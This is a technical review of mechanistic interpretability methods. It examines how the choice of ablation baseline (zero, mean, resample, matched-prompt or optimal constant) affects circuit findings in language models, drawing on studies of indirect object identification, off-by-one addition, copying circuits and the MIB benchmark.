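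Earlier researchers took shared components as evidence of a common procedure. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task in which the model names an object's colour. The two circuits in GPT-2 Medium shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads, and interventions indicated that they work in largely the same way. Li and Subramani object that one cannot tell from overlap alone whether two tasks share a procedure or both use components that every task needs. In their study, component circuits overlapped even for tasks as different as addition and science questions.

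Lists of components can also make circuits look more separate than they are. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines heads that lead a model to reuse material from its prompt. Searches based on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly shared some heads that also affected other relations. Researchers therefore have to test interventions across tasks as well as measure the overlap between two lists.

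### Circuits that failed their tests

Some circuit claims have failed tests, which an empty claim could not do. For example, ablating the neuron circuit for IOI had no effect on the accuracy it was supposed to support. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) provides other examples. It compared each of four published circuits from trained models with 100 random circuits.

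The IOI circuit and the circuit for comparing years were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit failed, because removing it was not significantly worse than removing a random one. The IOI and years circuits failed a test for unnecessary edges, because Shi and colleagues could remove about a fifth of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the years circuit without making either noticeably less faithful.

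They also warn against judging a circuit only by the damage from removing it. When they used activations from similar prompts as the baseline, ablating the whole model did less damage on the IOI and year-comparison tasks than ablating just the circuit. This did not happen when they used zeros as the baseline. With either baseline, though, they could test the circuit against random circuits under the same conditions, and it could pass or fail.

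These comparisons answer the trivialization objection in its original form, because some sets of components matter much more than others when the baseline is held constant. A narrower objection remains, and Li and Subramani have made it hard to dismiss. Even when a circuit matters far more than a random set, we can learn little about its task from it. Similarly, someone who discovers that people cannot read without a heart has learned something about hearts but very little about reading.

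### What a contrast between tasks adds

Comparing prompts within a single task can hide this problem. Suppose an MLP block helps the model recognize words. Changing the names in an IOI prompt changes the block's output, so the block appears to matter for IOI. Changing the numbers in an addition problem might also change its output, but a researcher who studies only IOI would miss this. Testing the block on both tasks would show whether its importance is specific to IOI.

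On Schaffer's account of causation, this adds a contrast to the effect. The original claim was that ablating a component causes the model to fail at IOI rather than succeed. The stronger claim adds that ablation causes the model to fail at IOI rather than at everything. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this stronger claim can hold for some circuits but not others. Removing features for facts about countries left accuracy at or near 100 per cent in most cases. Removing features for changing the form of verbs lowered accuracy on all the tasks, to as little as 62 to 73 per cent.

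*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes how neuroscientists locate language regions in the brain by comparing activity during sentences with activity during lists of non-words. Visual regions are active in both conditions, so the comparison removes them. A circuit, however, has to run from the input to the output, so it includes any general processing along the way.

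Hanna and his co-authors found such processing in their study of ten tasks and five models. Every MLP block was in every task's circuit, but the circuits shared few edges, with a median overlap of 0.11, or 0.10 after the researchers excluded everything that all the circuits shared. Two circuits can thus contain the same blocks but connect them differently. The overlap was also low for most pairs of tasks when the researchers built circuits from whole components, so the level of detail alone does not explain the much higher figure of 0.56 in Li and Subramani. The studies also chose circuits differently, since Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance, while Li and Subramani took a fixed percentage of components for each prompt.

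Hanna and colleagues also tested specificity by measuring a circuit's faithfulness on another task instead of removing the circuit. Median faithfulness was 0.14 or less for every grouping of tasks they compared, where 1 would match the full model. Parts that several tasks need may therefore be far from sufficient for any of them. In *Weight Patching* (2026), restoring neurons selected for one of six instruction-following tasks likewise tended to help that task most, though it helped the others somewhat.

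Comparing a circuit across tasks still requires choosing which tasks to compare. A circuit will look less specific beside closely related tasks than beside unrelated ones. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, for instance, had component circuits that overlapped by at least 0.76. Even tasks about different subjects can share a format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that two tasks partly used the same components, but both required a yes-or-no answer. The overlap might reflect how the model handles evidence or merely how it produces "yes" and "no".

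Comparing tasks can also remove too much. The head in Llama-3.2-3B that attends to digits in addition and names in IOI is not specific to either task, so a search for task-specific components would discard it. If it carries the names forward in IOI, an explanation of how the model completes those sentences has to include it. Contrasting prompts could show what the head carries in IOI, and a further comparison across tasks could show that it functions similarly in other tasks.

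## Findings repeated under several baselines

Researchers who cannot show that one baseline is right can repeat a test with several and rely on whatever holds under all of them. This reply from invariance addresses the trivialization objection because a researcher can no longer pick the one baseline that makes a component matter. It also addresses the incommensurability objection because two studies can support the same conclusion even if they measured different quantities.

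A change of baseline can affect the qualitative verdict that a component matters, the size of its effect, and the membership of the circuit. The toy network whose output is 2a + b, with a = 3 and b = 4 on the clean prompt, shows how these come apart:

| Baseline | Effect of a | Effect of b | Components with an effect of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 6 | 4 | a and b |
| a = 1, b = 2 | 4 | 2 | a |

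Both components matter under both baselines, but their effect sizes change with the baseline. A researcher who keeps only components with an effect of at least 3 therefore gets a different circuit under each one.

No component matters under every possible baseline, because replacing an activation with itself changes nothing. Anyone who claims that a finding is invariant therefore has to specify which baselines the claim covers.

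### Off-by-one addition

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* reports one of the clearest successes. It tests six language models by giving them examples in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and then asking for "3+3=". A model that has picked up the pattern answers 7 instead of the ordinary 6. All six models could do the task to some extent, and they improved with more examples.

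In one of these models, Gemma-2 9B, the researchers traced the extra step to 18 of the 672 attention heads. They propose that the model works out the ordinary sum in its early layers, and that three groups of heads then adjust it:

- Eight previous token heads look back from each answer in the examples to the equals sign before it, and register that the answer differs from the expected one.
- Six function induction heads retrieve this information at the final equals sign and supply the "+1".
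- Four consolidation heads in the last two layers help settle the answer.

With 16 examples in the prompt, the intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with their outputs on a matched prompt containing ordinary sums ("1+1=2", "2+2=4", "3+3="). The model never gave the off-by-one answer and always gave the ordinary sum. Ablating six random heads had little effect. The model again gave the off-by-one answer 0 per cent of the time and the ordinary sum 100 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced the six identified heads' outputs with zeros, or with average outputs from 100 ordinary-addition prompts.

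This agreement is persuasive because the baselines have different weaknesses. The matched and average activations both come from ordinary addition, where these heads are also active and tend to promote the ordinary sum. These replacements could therefore have pushed the model towards 6 instead of just removing the "+1". Zeros contain no signal for the ordinary sum. They can break a model, but this one still got every ordinary sum right, which would be unlikely if it were broken.

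In a further experiment, the researchers took prompts such as "2=2" followed by "3=", where the natural answer is 3, and added the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones without replacing anything. Together these outputs favoured 4. The heads contributed different parts of the effect. For a number x, one promoted x + 1, another promoted all digits greater than x, and a third suppressed x itself.

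The three ablations support the claim that the six heads are necessary for the "+1". They do not show that the effect is the same size under each baseline, because accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent, and the logits could have moved by quite different amounts.

It is even less certain which heads belong to the circuit. The researchers selected heads by patching from ordinary-addition prompts and keeping those with an effect above 2 per cent. A later search found six more heads that improved the circuit's faithfulness, and adding all six raised it from 78 to 89 per cent.

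Even the 78 per cent needs care. The logit difference here is the score for the ordinary answer minus the score for the off-by-one answer. It averaged 7.17 for the full model on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on off-by-one prompts. With only the circuit intact, it was 0.56 on off-by-one prompts, so the circuit covered

(7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26) = 78 per cent

of the distance between the two. But 0.56 is positive, which means that the circuit on average still preferred the ordinary answer. The heads may be necessary under three baselines without the circuit being sufficient for the task.

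### Circuits for rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is a more mixed case. Its main task is copying. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model has to supply the target. The rule is the same for all words, so the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing the task.

They drew words from four frequency bands, based on counts in the models' training text. A fifth condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which are openly available language models, here with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits. The baseline was resample ablation, using prompts in which random words from the same band replaced the five repeated words.

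Most of the variation between circuits appeared without any change in word frequency or baseline. In the largest model, circuits from different conditions had an average overlap of 0.37, while circuits from repeated searches within one condition had an average overlap of 0.39. A deliberate search can also find low-overlap circuits under a fixed baseline. Low overlap between conditions is therefore weak evidence that the models process rare and common words differently, although circuits for rarer words did tend to be bigger in the four larger models.

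To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers started from a strict core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the edges found in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy on words from that condition and from the others. If those edges were specialized, they should mainly have helped their own condition. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, or 97 per cent as much. The lowest percentage for any model was 81. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.028.

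The strict core recovered only 14 per cent of the circuits' accuracy in the largest model. A broader core, containing edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99 per cent in every model above 70 million parameters. The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy. If a model has several routes for part of a computation, ACDC may select a different one each time, and a route that appears in only some circuits is excluded from the strict core.

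Further controls support the idea of a common mechanism:

- Each of the 75 circuits was more accurate than all 100 random sets of edges of the same size.
- Removing a circuit left the model with an accuracy of at most 0.44 per cent.
- Exchanging activations between prompts from different frequency bands changed the answer as reliably as exchanging them within a band.
- EAP-IG selected largely different edges, but circuits found this way also had no consistent advantage on their own condition.

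A method that cannot detect specialization would also have found none. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue told the model to copy from the prompt, and another told it to answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads above the first layer damaged only the copying rule, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers damaged only the memorized one. The researchers then applied the same search and transfer test to these six models:

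| | Word frequencies in Pythia | Two rules in small models |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Gain on other conditions, as a share of the gain on the edges' own | 81 to 97% | −6% |

Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the procedure can detect specialization at least when it is this pronounced. The researchers acknowledge that they built the test case for this purpose and that competing mechanisms in ordinary language models might be harder to detect. The control also used resample ablation, so it provides little evidence about how sensitive the procedure is under other baselines.

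### The copying circuits under zero and mean ablation

The researchers repeated the transfer test with zeros and with averages over the altered prompts. The table shows how much accuracy changed when they added edges found in only one condition to the strict core. In each cell, the first number is the change for the edges' own condition and the second is for the other conditions.

| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
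|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.122 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 | 0.115 / 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.127 / 0.127 | 0.401 / 0.386 |
| 410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.361 / 0.293 |
| 1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.427 / 0.358 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.004 / 0.003 | 0.141 / 0.093 |

Under resample ablation, edges helped their own condition slightly more than other conditions, a statistically significant advantage in all five models. The advantage nearly vanished under zero ablation and was not significant in any model under mean ablation. The researchers conclude that it probably came from the resampling and that there is no reliable evidence of specialization.

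The overall finding holds up, but the two extra baselines support it less than they appear to. Zero ablation made the three larger models fail almost completely, and adding the edges raised their accuracy by at most 0.004, so an advantage of 0.02 could not have appeared under that baseline. The researchers note that this compresses the scale.

Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three larger models was between 0.048 and 0.069, two to four times as large as under resample ablation. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance, so the lack of significance does not show that the advantage had disappeared.

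The researchers are more careful about this in a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement. In Pythia-410M, circuits had a significant advantage of 0.019 on their own condition under resample ablation and a non-significant one of 0.002 under zero ablation. But when they compared the two results directly, the difference was not significant, so they did not call the first result an artefact. Claims of invariance need the same direct comparison, because effects on the same side of a significance threshold can still differ in size.

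The strict core fared worse than the transfer result. In the three larger models, its accuracy was 0.514, 0.417 and 0.124 under resample ablation. Under mean ablation it was at most 0.005, so the gains in the table start from near zero. The 99 per cent figure is for the broader core under resample ablation. The claim that rare and common words use the same mechanism is therefore more stable than the claim that these edges are enough for copying.

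*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, reports a similar pattern. It mainly used mean ablation to test selected attention heads. Under zero ablation, removing the heads still reduced accuracy, but the model's performance with only those heads intact was more variable.

One reason may be that the tests replace different amounts of the model. Ablating the six function induction heads in Gemma-2 leaves the other 666 heads unchanged, whereas a faithfulness test of a small circuit replaces nearly the whole model.

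### When baselines agree for the wrong reason

Suppose again that each baseline shows an effect for one in ten of the heads that play no part in a task. If a researcher chooses three baselines in advance and their errors are independent, 0.1 per cent of those heads will show an effect under all three (0.1³). If the errors always fall on the same heads, the figure stays at 10 per cent, because the second and third baselines rule out no more heads than the first.

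Baselines can err together because they share an experimental design. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this for tests that examine one component at a time in an otherwise intact model. A simplified version of the proof uses a network with the output

q + (1 − q)b

where q is the main route and b is a backup, and both are 1 on the clean prompt. While q is 1, the second term is zero and the output is 1 whatever value b has. Every possible baseline gives b an effect of exactly zero. But if q fails and becomes 0, the output is b, so the network now depends on the backup entirely. A component with no function at all would give the same results as b in the intact network, and trying more baselines would never distinguish them.

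The name mover heads in GPT-2 small and their backups come fairly close to this. In the same study, ablating the three name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

The method that found the backups measures each head's effect before and after the name movers are removed and picks out heads whose effect has grown. As a control, the researchers removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage. The method then ranked the backups no better than chance, so its earlier result depended on removing the name movers in particular, not on damage in general.

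*Circuit Condensation*, which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, provides another example of what single ablations miss. For indirect object identification, removing the whole resulting circuit lowered accuracy to a median of 0.52, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. Yet only 15 per cent of the circuit's edges mattered when removed individually. Anyone studying what the other 85 per cent do should vary which edges are removed together before trying another baseline.

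### Components that only one contrast reveals

Requiring invariance across baselines can also exclude components that the model uses. In the compiled program X-Proportion, keeping only edges that matter under both zero and resample ablation would exclude the edge that carries positions. The attention head needs those positions, so the resulting circuit is known to be incomplete.

The heads in GPT-2 small that carry the position of the repeated name are a similar case in a trained model. They have very little effect when only the name changes, which helps to establish that they carry position and does not cast doubt on their role.

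Adding a baseline can shorten the list of components that matter under every baseline, but never lengthen it. The list may then leave out components the task needs, as happened with the strict core in Pythia, though there the researchers varied the words rather than the baseline. In the largest model, the edges that appeared in all five conditions were not enough to do the task, while those that appeared in at least three were. Listing every component that matters under at least one baseline would bring back the trivialization objection, since with enough baselines the list would include the whole network.

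### Components that every task needs

Components that support everything a model does are likely to pass a test of invariance across baselines. If the model cannot process words without a certain MLP block, replacing the block's output with zeros, averages or many resampled activations will do harm. When Li and Subramani repeated their six-task study with mean ablation, ablating circuits made of whole components again damaged performance on other tasks about as much as on the circuits' own tasks. The second baseline confirmed that these components matter, but also that they are not very specific to any particular task.

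Faithfulness has the same bias towards general parts, because larger circuits leave less to ablate. A "circuit" that contains the entire model is perfectly faithful under every baseline, but does not explain how the model works. Researchers who select circuits for invariance should therefore compare circuits of equal size.

The function induction heads avoid this problem, because ablating them left the model able to add. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, ablating the same six heads also impaired the model at moving multiple-choice answers on by one letter, encoding letters with a Caesar cipher (which shifts them along the alphabet), and adding in base 8. In each case, the model went back towards the unshifted answer. The heads seem to serve a family of tasks that end with a shift, which is more informative than finding that they are needed for off-by-one addition or for everything.

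Selecting for agreement does not always favour general-purpose components. In the largest Pythia model, the strict core included all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the word to be copied, and attention sinks were under-represented. However, this agreement was across word frequencies, and all the circuits came from a copying task. The researchers would need to ablate the components on other tasks to find out which are specific to copying.

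### Claims that invariance can support

Invariance across baselines best supports claims that a model needs a particular group of components for a particular step. It supports the off-by-one result well because the baselines have different weaknesses, the researchers removed the heads together, removing random heads had little effect, and a related ability remained intact. The full claim is still relative to three baselines, but the result could be an artifact only if a different flaw in each baseline produced it.

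A claim that two conditions use the same mechanism is harder to support, because a test that fails to detect a difference can look like agreement. Under each baseline, the researcher has to show that the model still performs well enough for a difference to appear. For the copying circuits, this would mean repeating the two-rule control with zeros and averages as baselines, and reporting the smallest advantage that each version of the test could detect.

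Claims about the size of an effect, the exact list of edges or the sufficiency of a circuit should normally be stated relative to their original baseline. *Circuit Condensation*, for example, uses resample ablation throughout when comparing circuit sizes, and states that its edge counts do not mean a circuit works when all other activity is set to zero.

A result that changes with the baseline can also be useful. If a component matters under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, it may carry information that the original and replacement prompts share, or the zeros may have disrupted later components. A replacement prompt that changes only the suspected information can help decide between these explanations.

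## Optimal ablation, shared benchmarks and disclosure

Testing a finding under several baselines takes extra work, and the results may still disagree. The remaining reply is that researchers can agree on a standard. This could be a rule for calculating the baseline, a shared set of prompts that supply the replacement activations, or only a way of reporting whichever baseline they choose. Examples of all three now exist.

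### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that an ablation should measure how well the model could have done the task without the component. The researcher must therefore leave the rest of the model unchanged and choose a replacement that carries no information about the prompt. Zeros, an average over the task's prompts, and an activation from a randomly drawn prompt all meet this condition. An activation from a matched prompt does not, because the choice of match depends on the original prompt.

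Among the replacements that qualify, optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the model closest to its normal output:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's prompts

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output when the component is set to a, and the loss L measures how far apart the two are. Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The component's score is the average loss at a*. No formula gives a* directly, so they start from the component's average activation and adjust it step by step to reduce the loss.

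They argue for this rule by distinguishing two ways a replacement can harm performance. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model responds as if it had been given a different prompt or something absent from its training data. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

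Any replacement value that doesn't depend on the prompt deletes all the information the component carries about the prompt, so if one such value does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore call the least damaging constant "in a certain sense, a canonical choice". They concede that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value of a component may give the model some information.

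### A worked example

Suppose a model's output is the value of one component, which is 1, 1 and 4 on three prompts. The loss is the absolute difference between the ablated and normal outputs.

| Replacement | Loss on each prompt | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | 1, 1, 4 | 2 |
| 2 (the mean) | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 |
| Value from a random prompt | 1, 1, 2 on average | 1.33 |
| 1 (the optimal constant) | 0, 0, 3 | 1 |

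No random replacement can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant. Drawing from the three prompts gives the value 1 two thirds of the time, with a loss of 1, and the value 4 one third of the time, with a loss of 2. The average of these losses cannot be lower than the smaller of them. Li and Janson's proof extends this reasoning to any replacement drawn independently of the prompt.

The optimal score of 1 means that replacing the component with any constant raises the loss by at least 1. The trivialization objection relies on a component mattering relative to *some* baseline. A positive optimal score answers it for constant baselines, because the component then matters relative to *every* constant. An enormous vector that wrecks the output can't inflate the score, because the least harmful constant determines it. A component that has the same value on every prompt scores zero,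 however much damage replacing it with another value could do.

The answer does not extend to replacements that depend on the prompt. If each of the three prompts has a matched prompt on which the component takes the same value, patching from the match leaves the loss unchanged. The component then matters relative to every constant but not relative to the matched prompts. In practice, the search for a* may also stop before it reaches the true minimum, so the measured score is an upper bound on the true score. If the measured score is small but positive, a better constant might still leave the loss unchanged.

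The result still depends on the prompts and the loss. Without the third prompt, the component would always have the value 1 and its score would be zero. With squared instead of absolute differences, the constants 0, 2 and 1 give average losses of 6, 2 and 3, so the mean, 2, becomes optimal. Li and Janson point out that the mean is also the best constant in a real network if the loss is squared error and the rest of the network responds linearly to the component. They regard optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks.

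KL divergence counts any departure from the model's normal output as a loss, so a component can "matter" without helping the model answer correctly. The two heads in GPT-2 small that push against the correct name get positive scores, just like heads that help. Li and Janson considered measuring the loss against correct answers instead, but decided against it partly because an ablated model could then do better than the full one, and a researcher might discard parts that do shape the model's output.

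Optimal ablation also requires choosing whether token positions share a constant. For single components, Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each position, up to the length of the shortest prompt. For circuits, they trained one constant for use at every position. Applying these two versions to the positional edge of X-Proportion would lead to opposite conclusions. Separate constants could reproduce the position codes exactly, because those codes are the same in every string, so ablating the edge would not change the model's output. With a single constant, the attention head would receive the same code at every letter and could no longer select the earlier ones. Researchers who agree on optimal ablation can therefore still disagree about whether the edge belongs to the circuit, just as they did with zero and resample ablation.

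### Names and years in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks on indirect object identification. In their matched prompts, random, distinct names replaced the original ones. The table's third column gives the optimal score as a percentage of the loss under each baseline, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each baseline's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

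| Baseline | Average loss | Optimal score as a share of the loss | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample, random prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over altered prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing zero with a better constant removes about nine tenths of the damage caused by zero ablation. This supports the long-standing complaint that zeros disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task. The high correlation with matched prompts is weaker evidence, since it favours optimal ablation only if matched prompts already give roughly the right ranking. Li and Janson do think matched prompts were the best earlier method.

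The two methods also agree less than the correlation suggests. They give similar losses for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times as high with matched prompts. At most half of the components must account for nearly all of that difference, and the two methods give quite different effect sizes for those components.

Li and Janson then searched for circuits for indirect object identification and for the comparison of years, which they call Greater-Than. They looked for small sets of edges that keep the model's output close to normal when all other edges are ablated. For indirect object identification, the best circuits with 1,000 edges had a loss 32 per cent lower under optimal ablation than with matched prompts, 62 per cent lower than under mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than under resample ablation. Optimal ablation also gave by far the lowest losses for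 Greater-Than.

Optimal ablation selects its constants to lower the loss, so a lower loss was expected. Li and Janson therefore also argue that a good measure should rate highly the circuits that earlier researchers worked out by hand, since these came from a detailed study of the mechanism. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically found circuit of the same size had a loss 29 per cent lower than the manual circuit's for names and 42 per cent lower for years. Under the other baselines, even automatically found circuits with fewer edges had losses 84 to 85 per cent lower for names and 70 to 84 per cent lower for years.

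This argument depends on the quality of the manual circuits. Shi and colleagues could remove many edges from both without making either noticeably less faithful. A measure may rate these circuits as nearly optimal because they are good explanations, or because it puts too small a penalty on edges that contribute little.

Training constants could also increase what the model can compute. Li and Janson accept that this might happen if every ablated edge had its own constant, because the researcher could then tune thousands of them. They instead use one constant per component, which the component sends along all of its ablated edges. For attention heads, they allow only values that the head could write to the running sum.

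The constants also depend on which circuit the researcher keeps, so two circuits for the same task have different replacement values. Each circuit gets the most favourable constants available to it under the same rule, but the comparison does not hold the contrast fixed. ACDC cannot search with these constants directly because it would have to find new ones for every candidate circuit, so Li and Janson developed a method that learns the edges and the constants together.

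### How later researchers have used it

Optimal ablation has not become the standard. Li and Subramani list it among the alternatives to zero ablation and agree that zero is an arbitrary value, but in their study of six tasks they use zero ablation for the main results and mean ablation as a check.

Zhang and colleagues used optimal ablation alongside mean and resample ablation in September 2026. Their scores for four docstring circuits vary considerably with the ablation method. A score of 1 means the circuit separates the correct argument name from the top incorrect one as well as the full model does.

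| Docstring circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| ACDC, 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| ACDC, 52 edges | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

Under mean ablation, the smaller ACDC circuit looks almost perfect and the larger one mediocre, but the larger one is closer to the full model under optimal ablation. If the field adopted one of these conventions, everyone would agree on the ranking, but the ranking would depend on which convention was chosen.

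Zhang and colleagues mainly ask whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. Under optimal ablation, the manual circuit for indirect object identification agreed with GPT-2 small on almost every prompt that the model answers correctly, but on only 10.0 per cent of those it gets wrong. Agreement on errors was 15.2 per cent under mean ablation and 40.6 per cent under resample ablation. Li and Janson's loss rewards closeness to the full model on every prompt, including those the model gets wrong, but the optimal constants did not restore the missing errors. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues added back attention heads that the circuit omits, which raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent. This suggests that the circuit was incomplete and that a better baseline could not have fixed it.

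The strongest objection to optimal ablation is that the optimal constant may be a value the component never takes. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite this as a reason to prefer activations from another prompt, which the model does produce. Li and Janson reply that nearly every intervention on one component creates an unnatural combination of activations, because a network's activations largely determine one another. They add that a natural activation can also give the model wrong information, as when it comes from a prompt about somebody else. Their reply weakens the case for requiring natural activations, but it does not show that the optimal constant is harmless, since the loss can be low even if the model reaches the right output by an unusual route.

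Optimal ablation does have an advantage where no good matched prompt exists. To study the effect of the word "not", a researcher might compare "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later word by one position, so patching by position would put the activation for "a" where the first prompt has "city". Optimal ablation avoids this problem because it replaces activations with a constant, which requires no second prompt. Researchers who want to study ordinary text instead of constructed sentences will often lack a good matched prompt.

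### A benchmark with fixed counterfactuals

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) standardizes the data but not the rule for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues built it to compare methods for locating circuits and, in a separate track, methods for locating variables in a model's activations. The circuit track covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the science questions of ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

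Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual, which supplies the replacement activations. Entrants develop their methods on public data, and the organizers score the resulting circuits on a private test set. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactual, like the metric, "defines the task to a large extent". If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, for example, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name.

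The metric starts from a normalized faithfulness score, which Mueller and colleagues take from earlier work by Samuel Marks and colleagues. As on Hanna and colleagues' scale, the fully ablated model scores 0 and the full model 1. Entrants submit circuits of several sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model upwards. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges, the benchmark's two scores are

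CPR = the area under f(k) for k from 0 to 1

CMD = the area between f(k) and 1 over the same range

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far their behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size, and another's have 0.9. The first method has a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5, while the second has 0.9 and 0.1. The first method scores better on CPR and worse on CMD because its circuits outperform the full model.

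In the original comparison, Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods estimate each part's effect from gradients or learn which parts to switch off. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes eight further methods that three teams entered on the circuit track. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and got the highest CPR on most of the tasks it entered. Another resampled the training prompts and discarded edges that helped on some samples and hurt on others, which gave particularly low CMD scores. The organizers concluded that no method was a clear winner, because the best one seemed to depend on the metric.

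Performance also varied between models. A method that scores entire paths from input to output had a CMD of 0.02 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which tied the best result. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 for random selection.

### What the rankings compare

Two methods are directly comparable when they have scores for the same model, task and metric. Both were tested on the same private prompts and counterfactuals and scored with the same formula, so a better score cannot come from a more favourable baseline, which was an important source of confusion in the earlier literature.

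The scores are not comparable with most published results on individual circuits. Wang and colleagues reported 87 per cent for a single circuit of 26 heads under mean ablation, while a CPR or CMD sums over many circuits under counterfactual ablation. Li and Janson's results are in units of KL divergence. Even the two scores for a single entry can refer to different circuits. The ensemble method had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 for names in GPT-2 small. A curve with an average height of 2.43 must be at least 1.43 away from 1 on average, so the same circuits cannot have produced both scores.

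The area also gives little weight to small circuits. Circuits with more than half of the model's edges cover half of the range from 0 to 1, while those with less than 1 per cent cover a hundredth of it. The 1,000-edge circuits in Li and Janson's comparison contain about 3 per cent of GPT-2 small's edges, so a method could be excellent at finding circuits of that size and gain very little in the rankings.

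The shared task's organizers also compared baselines for edge attribution patching (EAP), the simpler forerunner of EAP-IG, which uses a single gradient to estimate the effect of replacing each edge's value. They report results for searches that used averages, optimal constants or counterfactual activations as the replacement values. They evaluated all the resulting circuits with counterfactual ablation, so the comparison shows how fixing the counterfactual for evaluation affects the other baselines. They also tested EAP on a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification. The score for that test measures how well a method separates the circuit's edges from the others.

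| Values used in the search | Known circuit (1 is best) | CMD, names, GPT-2 (0 is best) | CMD, names, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, names, GPT-2 (higher is better) | CPR, names, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Optimal constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |

In GPT-2 small, searching with counterfactual activations was far better on both metrics. We would expect this when the search and the test use the same baseline, and it does not show that optimal constants are a poor choice for other purposes. But the same search had the lowest CPR in Qwen-2.5, so the advantage is not guaranteed. The search also did slightly worse than the other two at recovering the known circuit. Those differences are small and come from a single model, but they are a reason not to treat a high leaderboard rank as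 proof that a method has found the mechanism.

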